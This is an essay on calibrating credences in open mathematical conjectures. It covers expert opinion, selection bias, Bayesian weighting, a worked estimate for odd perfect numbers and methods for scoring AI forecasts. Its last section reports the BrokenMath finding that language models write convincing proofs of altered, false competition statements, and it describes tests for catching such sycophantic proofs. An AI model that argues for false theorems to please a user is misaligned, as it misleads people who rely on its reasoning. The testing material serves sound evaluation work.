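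A guided search for the counterexample could have been short. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) reconstructs it in a few pages of algebra. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be factorised, so any polynomial map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and a component that factorises is a counterexample. In two variables the simplest candidate is x + x²y = x(1 + xy), but a theorem from 1955 excludes it. Van den Essen added a term to get x + x²y + x³z, made the other two components linear in z, and took the simplest choice at each later step. The result is essentially Alpöge's map.

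Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, at first assumed that extending x + x²y itself to three variables was too much to hope for, but it can be extended too. The derivation looks easier than the original search would have been, because its starting point came from studying the finished example. Still, a specialist could have carried out every step decades earlier.

Much of the earlier effort had gone into proofs, including many false ones. Moh (2008) rejects one of these, for the two-variable case, in *Comment on a Paper by Yucai Su On Jacobian Conjecture*. In 1983, Moh had proved that case for polynomials of degree up to 100, which may have made the conjecture seem more likely to hold in three variables, where it fails at degree seven. Even so, van den Essen reported suspicions that the conjecture might be false in many variables, according to a 2024 copy of Wikipedia's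 article on Knowledge (XXG).

The two-variable case was still open when Tao wrote in July. An AI should lower its credence in that case, since the same general intuition supported both it and the case that Alpöge's counterexample refuted. But the reduction should be smaller than it would be without Moh's theorem, which rules out any two-variable counterexample as simple as Alpöge's.

### A scorecard

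| Conjecture | Evidence of earlier opinion | Answer | How it was settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | divided, according to Kalai in 2010 | false | Santos built a polytope in 43 dimensions, 2010 |
| Polynomial Hirsch | Kalai in 2010 thought even a linear bound possible | false | AI disproof, November 2026 |
| Unit distance | Erdős believed it for decades, and Gowers thinks most people did | false | AI construction from number theory, May 2026 |
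| Jacobian, three or more variables | some suspicions by 2024 | false | explicit map found with AI, July 2026 |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | Freedman and colleagues looked for a counterexample in 2009 | false | AI disproof, December 2026 |
| ETH | 70% (Williams, 2019) | false | AI algorithm, October 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles began seven years' work on a proof in 1986 | true | Wiles's proof, 1994 |
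| Three-dimensional Poincaré | strong belief, as Dylan Thurston recalled in 2010 | true | Grigori Perelman's proof, 2002–2003 |
| Kakeya, three dimensions | Tao published a strategy for a proof in 2014 | true | Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's proof, 2025 |
| Riemann hypothesis | at least 90% (Gowers, 2023) | true | proof found with AI, November 2026 |

The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture is that a set containing a needle in each direction must be three-dimensional in a technical sense, even though it can have zero volume.

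Six of the ten conjectures were false, but only the disproof of the unit distance conjecture clearly overturned a firm and common belief. Opinion on the Hirsch, Jacobian and four-dimensional Poincaré conjectures was divided or uncertain, and a 70% estimate for ETH leaves a 30% chance that it is false. People believed all four true conjectures strongly enough to say so or to spend years on a proof. This suggests that the strength of expert belief is evidence about whether a conjecture is true.

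However, the evidence about earlier opinion is uneven. Kalai, Thurston and Gowers (on unit distances) described earlier beliefs only after the answer was known. The entries for Fermat and Kakeya record what people chose to work on, which shows confidence that a proof was worth seeking but gives no probability.

### Why famous reversals give a biased base rate

We can't estimate what share of conjectures are true from a list of famous cases, because such lists favor surprises. Lipton's list contains only wrong guesses, and nobody would compile a similar list of conjectures that turned out as expected. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes an AI system for translating proofs into Lean, covers both the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The latter is the claim that any network that cannot be split by removing one edge has a collection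 of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. Because the proof confirms the conjecture, a list of surprises would leave it out.

Even a complete list of settled conjectures would be biased if true and false ones were not equally easy to settle. Suppose researchers propose 100 claims that some problem is hard for a computer, and 80 of the claims are true. They prove only 5% of the true claims, because proving hardness is difficult, but refute half of the false ones, because finding a faster algorithm is easier. That gives 4 proofs and 10 refutations. Although 71% of the 14 settled claims are false, 88% of the 86 open claims are true.

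Lipton gives examples from complexity theory where expert opinion was wrong. In one, most experts thought that a restricted type of program couldn't compute the majority vote of its inputs, and Lipton himself had worked hard to prove this. David Barrington then showed that such programs could. ETH and the other hardness claims refuted in 2026 fit the same pattern. These cases show that experts have underestimated algorithms, but they don't show that most open hardness claims are false.

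A fairer estimate starts with conjectures chosen without regard to whether they are true, such as the random sample of 200 recent conjectures from Jenne and colleagues. If all the answers that AI models proposed are correct, between 27.5% and 65% of those conjectures are true, depending on how the unsettled ones turn out. The sample came from 1,924 conjectures that passed two rounds of automated screening, mostly in combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry. Some counterexamples relied on careless wording, so the range for the conjectures as intended may be higher.

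Of the claims in Erdős problems settled by October 2026, 71% turned out to be true. That figure leaves out the unsettled problems, so it has the bias described above. A good historical study would take every conjecture published in certain journals in, say, 1980, follow each to the present, and count the unsettled ones separately. It would also record how much attention each had received.

### Pak's argument for more attempts at disproof

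In Quanta Magazine's *The Subtle Art of the Mathematical Conjecture*, Robbert Dijkgraaf described the great conjectures as unproved statements that are "most likely true". The combinatorialist Igor Pak responded to this kind of confidence in his 2020 essay *What if they are all wrong?*, arguing that mathematicians put too little effort into disproving conjectures because they assume that well-known ones are true. A 2025 interview with Pak is titled *Igor Pak : "Beaucoup de conjectures mathématiques sont fausses"* ("Many mathematical conjectures are false") (Laurens, 2025).

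Pak later helped to refute one himself, the bunkbed conjecture. It concerns two identical copies of a network, one above the other, with vertical posts joining some matching points. Edges within the copies are deleted at random. Let A and B be points on the lower level, and let C be the point directly above B. According to the conjecture, A is always at least as likely to remain connected to B as to C. IFLScience reports that Pak explained the lack of searches for a counterexample by asking, "Why look for a counterexample if the conjecture is so obviously true?"

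Pak, Nikita Gladkov and Aleksandr Zimin found a counterexample by adapting an earlier counterexample to a related conjecture. According to UCLA, theirs has 7,222 points and 14,422 edges, and the two probabilities differ by about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰. The group had given up on finding a counterexample with AI, and no simulation could have detected such a small difference.

We can test Pak's advice with a calculation. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.9 in a conjecture. A month of work on a proof would succeed with probability 0.01 if the conjecture is true, and a month of searching for a counterexample would succeed with probability 0.2 if it is false. The proof attempt then has a 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 chance of success, and the search has a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance. The search is the better use of the month, even though the AI is fairly sure the conjecture is true.

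One good reply to Pak is that a proof is often worth more than a disproof. Bloom expected some mathematicians to be disappointed that the unit distance counterexample did not bring the powerful new geometric tools that a proof probably would have. But Dijkgraaf himself thinks that refuting a great conjecture can be better news than proving it, since the attempt to derive Euclid's fifth postulate ended in the discovery of new geometries. Another good reply is that the two kinds of effort overlap because, as Gowers points out, failed attempts at disproof can lead to a proof. A mathematician may therefore have tried many times to refute a conjecture without counting it as a separate project.

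Pak's argument is strongest where people have worked on only one side of a question. According to Lipton, the topologist Christopher Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove a claim about knotted spheres, then tried to prove the opposite and succeeded in hours. (A reader corrected Lipton's statement of the result, which concerns two-dimensional spheres in five dimensions.) The argument implies that decades without a counterexample may be much weaker evidence than they appear, because q_F depends on how hard people looked for one. It doesn't imply that conjectures are usually false.

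### Counting the same failures twice

Experts have often already taken failed attempts into account when they give an opinion. In the 2019 poll, Tom Wong said that there was probably no fast way to factorise large numbers. His reason was that so much effort had gone into looking for one. If an AI lowers its credence in such an algorithm because the searches failed, then lowers it again because Wong doubts that one exists, it counts the same evidence twice.

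Another problem with the unit distance conjecture is that belief in it reduced the effort to disprove it. Bloom thinks Erdős was encouraged as decades passed without a better construction than the grid, and so people worked mostly on a proof. The later decades without a better construction were therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than the early ones. In a comment under *Guessing the Truth*, Tao also considers it thin evidence by itself when people conjecture that the examples they know are the best possible, because they may simply lack imagination.

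Suppose specialists began with a credence of 0.8 in a conjecture. If a counterexample existed, they would have had a 0.3 chance of finding one in the first decade. They then became convinced that the conjecture was true, and the chance fell to 0.02 in each of the next seven decades.

| How the silence is counted | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its actual detection probability | 6.6 | 0.87 |
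| Every decade as if it were like the first | 69 | 0.986 |
| The specialists make that mistake, and the AI adopts their credence and counts the silence again | 1,200 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the AI's doubt is less than a hundredth of what the evidence justifies. It would make the same kind of mistake if it treated specialists as independent witnesses. If it counted the opinions of 50 specialists as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their agreement would multiply the odds by more than 600 million. But the specialists have read the same papers and heard about the same failed attempts, so most of their agreement comes from shared evidence.

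To avoid counting the same evidence twice, an AI should ask why specialists hold their opinion and use only the reasons it hasn't already taken into account. If it knows how thorough the searches for a counterexample were, it learns nothing from a specialist who says "nobody has found a counterexample." But it learns a great deal if the specialist says "I spent two years trying to build a counterexample, and every attempt failed for the same reason," because that search may not be recorded anywhere else.

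## Combining the evidence into one credence and testing it

For a single conjecture, an AI may have to weigh failed proofs, checked cases, a random model and expert opinion. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, so on a logarithmic scale the AI only has to add. In base 10, a ratio of 10 adds 1 to the log of the odds, a ratio of 2 adds 0.30, and a ratio of 1/2 subtracts 0.30. The procedure has six steps:

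1. Fix the exact statement.
2. Choose a base rate for claims of that kind, before counting any evidence about this one.
3. Add the log of each likelihood ratio.
4. Discount what overlaps, by working out each ratio as if the AI already knew everything it has counted so far. Evidence that was bound to follow from earlier evidence adds 0.
5. Vary the doubtful inputs one at a time.
6. Report a range, and name the input most responsible for it.

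The worked example is the conjecture that no odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its proper divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 is. The conjecture is still open, according to MathWorld's *Odd Perfect Number*. Inputs marked "illustrative" are invented.

### The statement and the base rate

Google DeepMind has published a Lean version of the conjecture, which states that every perfect number is even. One of the false OEIS disproofs relied on a translation that wrongly allowed n = 0, but the same error would not matter here, because 0 is even. A computer can check whether any given odd number is perfect, so the conjecture must be true if it is undecidable, and the AI needs no separate entry for that case.

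In 1638 René Descartes wrote that he saw no reason why an odd perfect number could not exist. Someone in his position had little evidence except how such claims usually turn out. In the random sample of 200 recent conjectures, between 27.5% and 65% could be true, so the example starts from an illustrative credence of 0.5. This corresponds to odds of 1 and log odds of 0.

An analogy can count toward the base rate or as later evidence, but not both. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti, 2022) separates the two uses. When Pierre Deligne proved a close analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in 1973, mathematicians gained new evidence, which belongs in a likelihood ratio. Someone who notices a resemblance between facts already known gains no new evidence, but may still have a good reason to choose a different starting credence.

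### How the search limit works

The current limit, which has 2,201 digits, comes from a long proof by cases, not from testing every odd number up to it. A computer checks most of the cases.

Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, including n itself, so that n is perfect when σ(n)/n = 2. Leonhard Euler proved that an odd perfect number N must have the form pᵉm², where p is a prime that does not divide m, and both p and e leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Every other prime factor of N therefore appears to an even power.

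This already rules out some combinations of primes. Suppose 3, 5 and 7 all divide N. Neither 3 nor 7 can be the special prime p, so each appears at least squared. Each prime power multiplies σ(N)/N by a factor of its own, and these three contribute at least

13/9 × 6/5 × 57/49 = 2.016

Further primes can only raise the figure, which is already above 2, so N cannot be perfect.

A second rule lets the program work from one prime to the next. If pᵃ is the highest power of p that divides N, then σ(pᵃ) divides 2N, so its odd prime factors divide N too. If the highest power of 11 is 11¹⁸, for example, then N is also divisible by σ(11¹⁸) = 6,115,909,044,841,454,629, which is prime. The program tries each possible exponent for the new prime and continues until σ(N)/N is too large or N exceeds the target. Some branches stall at a number with hundreds of digits that nobody has factorised. In those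 cases the program works out how large the smallest remaining prime factor of N could be and tries every prime up to that size.

Ochem and Rao (2012), in *Odd perfect numbers are greater than 10^1500*, raised the lower bound on odd perfect numbers to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ from the 10³⁰⁰ that Brent, Cohen and te Riele reached in 1991. The record Ochem keeps at LIRMM, a computer science laboratory in Montpellier, now gives 10²²⁰⁰. It also lists an unpublished lower bound of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ on Euler's m, which Ochem computed to strengthen a random model devised by Carl Pomerance.

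### Pomerance's heuristic

Pomerance's argument estimates how many odd perfect numbers chance alone would produce.

1. If N = pᵉm² is perfect, then σ(pᵉ) × σ(m²) = 2pᵉm². Since σ(pᵉ) leaves remainder 1 on division by p, the whole of pᵉ must divide σ(m²).
2. So once m is fixed, there are few choices for pᵉ. For m near 10¹⁰⁰⁰, σ(m²) has fewer than 5,000 prime factors, even counting repeats.
3. For each choice, m² must divide σ(pᵉ) × σ(m²). If the remainder behaves as if random, this happens with probability about 1/m².
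4. Adding 5,000/m² over all odd m above 10¹⁰⁰⁰ gives an expected number of odd perfect numbers below 10⁻⁹⁹⁶.

The 1991 limit implies that m is above roughly 10⁷⁵, which puts the same sum below 10⁻⁷². Either figure is small enough to exclude a coincidence, so the AI doesn't have to rely on the unpublished bound.

The AI should not use 10⁻⁹⁹⁶ as its credence, because the same reasoning fails badly for even numbers. The fifth perfect number is 33,550,336 = 2¹² × 8,191. Somebody who applied the random model to larger numbers of the form p × 2ᵏ would expect about 0.001 more perfect numbers, but mathematicians know of at least 47 more. The model leaves out the fact that σ(2ᵏ) is always exactly one less than 2 × 2ᵏ, which makes p × 2ᵏ perfect whenever p = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 is prime. An odd perfect number could exist for some comparable reason that nobody has noticed.

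The heuristic and the search limit therefore belong in a single entry. The heuristic uses the limit as an input, and together they rule out a coincidence but not a hidden reason. In this table, the probabilities before any search and the 0.3 are illustrative, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Possibility | Before any search | Chance of finding none up to the limit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
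| No odd perfect number exists | 0.50 | 1 | 0.943 |
| One exists by coincidence | 0.40 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One exists for a hidden reason | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.057 |

If the conjecture is false, the search had a 0.1 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.06 chance of finding nothing. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.06 = 16.7, and its base-10 log is 1.22.

The probability of a hidden reason is the hardest input to justify. Ideally it would come from a record of how often random models have failed. In *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter looks for such failures but excludes cases where a factorisation or a small divisor explains an equation's behaviour, because those reasons are easy to find. That exclusion is right for odd perfect numbers, since people have had centuries to find the easy reasons.

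### The failed proofs

The failed proofs count against the conjecture only to the extent that they were likely to succeed if it were true. *Solving the Odd Perfect Number Problem* (2012) lists three traditional approaches: raising the proven minimum for the number of different prime factors of an odd perfect number N, raising the proven minimum for N itself, and restricting the remainders N can leave when divided by other numbers. In all three, mathematicians look for a contradiction among the conditions that N must satisfy, so the failures are far from independent evidence.

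A number that Descartes found shows why many of these attempts could not have worked:

198,585,576,189 = 3² × 7² × 11² × 13² × 22,021

Descartes's number, 198,585,576,189 = 3² × 7² × 11² × 13² × 22,021, would be an odd perfect number if 22,021 were prime, but 22,021 = 19² × 61. Mathematicians call such a number a spoof. Any argument against odd perfect numbers that still works when 22,021 is treated as prime would also rule out this number, which exists, so the argument must contain an error. Such an argument would fail whether or not an odd perfect number exists, so its failure is no evidence either way. The same is true of attempted proofs of P ≠ NP that a barrier theorem blocks. Some methods do distinguish spoofs from real perfect numbers. According to *The sum of the reciprocals of the prime divisors* (2024), a bound by Acquaah and Konyagin on the largest prime factor excludes Descartes's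 spoof.

Recent work mostly rules out odd perfect numbers of special forms. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (2026) deals with particular values of the smallest prime factor. *On odd perfect numbers with exactly one even exponent greater than 2* (2026) finds that if the prime with the larger even exponent is 3, such a number would need more than 43.5 billion prime factors. Some papers also claim complete proofs. *There Are No Odd Perfect Numbers* (2021) offers a short one, but MathWorld still listed the question as unsolved five years later.

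For illustration, we assume that the proof attempts would have succeeded with probability 0.3 if the conjecture is true. We also assume that attempts to construct an odd perfect number would have succeeded with probability 0.1 if the conjecture is false and the first example lies beyond the limit. Both kinds of attempt failed, so the two-sided rule gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, whose base-10 log is −0.11.

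### Adding up and varying the inputs

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 0.5 | odds of 1 | 0.00 |
| Search limit and Pomerance's heuristic | 16.7 | +1.22 |
| Failed proofs and failed constructions | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| The many known conditions on N | 1 | 0.00 |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 0.00 |
| Total | odds of 13 | +1.11 |

Odds of 13 to 1 are a credence of 0.93.

The two zeros near the bottom, for the known conditions and for expert opinion, come from the discount for overlap. In 1888 the mathematician James Joseph Sylvester wrote that an odd perfect number's escape from the "complex web of conditions" around it would be "little short of a miracle". The search limit is built from conditions of this kind, so the AI has already counted most of them. They are also weaker evidence than they seem, since perfect numbers that are even exist despite having to satisfy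 very strict conditions. Expert opinion largely repeats the same reasons. For example, *Odd Perfect Numbers Have At Least Nine Distinct Prime Factors*, by Pace Nielsen, cites Pomerance's heuristic for the view that odd perfect numbers are very unlikely. If the AI gave the conditions a ratio of 3 and expert opinion a ratio of 5, its credence would be 0.995, leaving a fourteenth of the doubt that the evidence justifies.

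The next table changes one illustrative input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Values tried | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.85 to 0.97 |
| If the conjecture is false, chance that there is a hidden reason | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| If there is a hidden reason, chance that the first example lies beyond the limit | 0.3 | 0.8 to 0.1 | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| Chance that somebody would have found a proof of a true conjecture | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.05 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

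The AI could tell a user that its credence is about 0.93, with a range of 0.83 to 0.98, and that the main uncertainty is whether some unknown structure could produce an odd perfect number. The range assumes that only one input is badly wrong. If both inputs about the hidden reason take their most pessimistic values, the credence drops to 0.66.

By naming the main cause, the AI also shows the user what would change its answer. Raising the search limit again would change it little. A theorem that excluded a broad class of possible structures could change it much more. A new family of spoofs with fewer and fewer composite factors treated as primes could also change it much more, but in the opposite direction.

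### Choosing between proof and disproof

The credence p also helps the AI decide what to try next. Let r_T be the chance that one more unit of effort would produce a proof if the claim is true, and r_F the chance that the same effort would produce a disproof if it is false. The AI should spend the next unit on proof if p × r_T is larger than (1 − p) × r_F, and on disproof if it is smaller. It should base both rates on measured results where possible, since the Princeton study found that a model's own forecasts were about six times too high.

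This is the search planner's problem with two cells, "true" and "false". In the general version, as Stone and colleagues state it, the planner divides a fixed number of hours among the cells to maximize the sum of each cell's probability times its detection probability. After each failure, the planner updates the cells' probabilities and uses them to divide the next hours.

The figures supporting Pak's advice were p = 0.9, r_T = 0.01 and r_F = 0.2 per month. They favor trying to disprove the claim first, even though it is probably true. If r_F stays at 0.2 for each further month of searching, the AI should proceed as follows.

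| Failed months of searching for a disproof | Credence | Chance of a proof next month | Chance of a disproof next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.0090 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.0092 | 0.0163 |
| 2 | 0.934 | 0.0093 | 0.0133 |
| 3 | 0.946 | 0.0095 | 0.0108 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.0096 | 0.0087 |

After four months of failed attempts at disproof, the AI should switch to trying to prove the claim, because the odds that the claim is true then exceed r_F/r_T, which is 20 here. Failed months of proof attempts slowly lower those odds, and after ten of them the AI should go back to disproof for a month.

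However, the chance of success rarely stays the same over repeated attempts. Suppose the search method has a 0.4 chance of suiting the problem, and a suitable method has a 0.5 chance of succeeding each month, while an unsuitable one never succeeds. The first month then has a 0.2 chance of refuting a false claim, but after two failed months the third has only a 0.07 chance, so the AI should switch after two months instead of four. If a proof is worth twice as much as a disproof, the AI should also double the figures for proof, and it would then switch after one month even if r_F stayed at 0.2.

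For odd perfect numbers, the odds of 13 mean that the next unit of effort should go to seeking a disproof only if r_F is more than 13 times r_T. Raising the search limit from 10²²⁰⁰ to 10²³⁰⁰ is unlikely to meet that standard. Under the heavy-tailed prior, in which the first counterexample exceeds 10ᵏ with probability 1/k, if the smallest odd perfect number is above 10²²⁰⁰, it has only a 4% chance of being below 10²³⁰⁰. With a credence of 0.93 that no odd perfect number exists, the chance of finding one in that range is about 0.003.

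### Scoring an AI on claims settled later

An AI that has read about a conjecture's proof can give the conjecture a credence of 0.99 without any skill at weighing evidence. A fair test therefore uses conjectures settled after the AI's training data ended. The tester copies their statements from sources older than that cutoff, turns off web search, records the AI's credences and scores them against the answers.

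Many claims are now available for testing an AI's credences. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that about 380 of roughly 1,000 catalogued Erdős problems had been solved by September 2025, and that about 50 more were solved in early 2026. Obscure claims are useful too, because the AI is less likely to have absorbed a general opinion about them. For example, *Disproofs of two conjectures concerning nondeficient numbers* (2026) refutes two claims about nondeficient numbers, which include the perfect numbers and are defined as those n for which the sum of divisors σ(n) is at least 2n.

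Fifty claims are a weak test of calibration. If an AI gives each of 50 unrelated claims a credence of 0.8, it should expect 40 to be true, but anything from 34 to 46 would be unsurprising. With 500 claims, the corresponding range is 382 to 418.

The log score separates strong confidence from extreme confidence, which the Brier score barely does. It is −log₂ of the probability that the AI gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits, and lower is better.

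| Credence | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Log score if true | Log score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.865 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹⁹⁶ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3,309 |

An AI that took Pomerance's heuristic at face value and turned out to be wrong would lose 3,309 bits on that one claim under the log score. Under the Brier score, it would do only slightly worse than an AI that had given a credence of 0.93. The log score is therefore better at exposing an AI that trusts a random model too much, but a single such error can outweigh everything else in the average, so a tester should report both scores.

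### The bias from scoring only settled claims

The claims that people settle are not a random sample. In the earlier example of 100 hardness claims, 80 are true, and researchers prove 5% of the true ones and refute half of the false ones. An AI that gives every claim a credence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score over all 100 would be 0.16. But the tester sees only 4 proofs and 10 refutations, and on those 14 claims the AI scores 0.47, which is worse than if it had said 0.5 every time.

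One remedy is to weight each settled claim by one divided by the chance that somebody would have settled it. Each proof then counts as 1/0.05 = 20 claims and each refutation as 1/0.5 = 2, which restores the 80 true claims, the 20 false ones and the score of 0.16. But the tester has to know both settlement rates, and with so few proofs, the weighted score depends heavily on each proof.

A better remedy is to have the AI state, for each conjecture, the chance that somebody will prove it by a certain date, the chance that somebody will disprove it by then, and the chance of neither. In this example, the right figures are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.86. The tester can score all 100 claims on that date, including those still unsettled. However, these forecasts test the AI's credence in a claim only in combination with its estimates of how hard the claim is to settle.

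The subject matter is also uneven. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from problems posed by Erdős. A good score on those is mainly evidence about similar problems, and an AI could get one while being badly calibrated about other subjects, such as topology.

### Coherence checks that need no answers

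Some faults show up without any settled claims. An AI's credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and its credence in a claim should never exceed its credence in a known consequence. The conjecture about odd perfect numbers offers a convenient chain:

- No odd number above 1 is a harmonic divisor number, meaning a number whose divisors have a whole-number harmonic mean (Ore's conjecture).
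- No odd number is perfect.
- No odd multiple of 3 is perfect.

Every perfect number is a harmonic divisor number, so each claim implies the next, and the credences should never fall down the list. A tester should ask about each claim in a separate conversation, since an AI that sees them together can adjust its answers to make them consistent.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports tests of this kind on two systems, although with questions about texts instead of mathematics. The systems were Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of prose, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. The researchers asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was not right, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

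| System | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 7% |
| Qwen, probability stated in words | 0.122 | 12% |
| Qwen, probability of the first word of the answer | 0.293 | 42% |

Changing how a probability was read from the same model changed its incoherence by more than a factor of two. When the probability was read from the first word, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev's errors were smaller, but still about five times as large as random variation between repeated calls would produce. Newer or larger models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for negations almost perfectly.

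A failed check can prove that a system is miscalibrated. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Exactly one label is right for each item, so the true frequencies must add up to 1, and the averages exceeded them by 0.14 in total, whichever labels were right. The same argument works for open conjectures. If an AI's credences in 100 claims average 0.70 and its credences in their negations average 0.45, it is overconfident by at least 0.15 in total, even if nobody ever settles any of the claims.

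Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much miscalibration such checks can establish. Kato applied the method to four systems on two datasets. One of the eight combinations did not qualify for the full test, and the other seven showed some miscalibration, with lower bounds from 0.029 to 0.194.

Passing these checks does not prove that an AI is calibrated, since an AI that gives 0.9 to every false claim and 0.1 to its negation is perfectly coherent. An incoherent pair of answers does not always show miscalibration either. In one of Kato's examples, a system answers 1 when A is true and 0 when A is false, but always answers 0.5 when asked about "not A". If A is true half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, although each pair adds up to 0.5 or 1.5. A tester needs a pattern across many items to prove miscalibration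 on each question.

### Models that argue for false theorems

Language models also sometimes offer proofs of false statements when a user asks for them. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered problems from recent mathematics competitions to make the statements false, then asked language models to prove them. The best model they tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Later models may do better, but the result shows why an AI should treat a model's informal proof as evidence with a likelihood ratio rather than as a proof.

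Suppose a model offers a convincing argument for 29% of false statements and, as an illustrative figure, 60% of true ones. Its argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.29 = 2.1, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.67. For a famous open problem, the ratio is probably much closer to 1. The model is unlikely to find a real proof, so nearly all its "proofs" will be wrong, and it may produce them about as often whether the claim is true or false. A proof that Lean accepts is far stronger evidence, provided that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended claim.

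A tester can use Descartes's number by asking the model to prove that no odd number satisfies the equation for a perfect number when one composite factor is treated as prime. Descartes's number makes that statement false, but it looks so much like the open conjecture that a model inclined to please may adapt familiar arguments to it. The tester can also check a purported proof of the conjecture itself by substituting 22,021 for the special prime, because the proof is wrong if no step fails.

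For a conjecture with no convenient spoof, the tester can ask the model for a proof in one conversation and a disproof in another. If the model gives both, at least one contains a serious error, and the tester can tell this without knowing whether the conjecture is true. Repeating the test over many open conjectures gives a lower bound on the rate of false proofs. For example, if the model gives both a proof and a disproof for 30 conjectures out of 100, at least 30 of its arguments are wrong.
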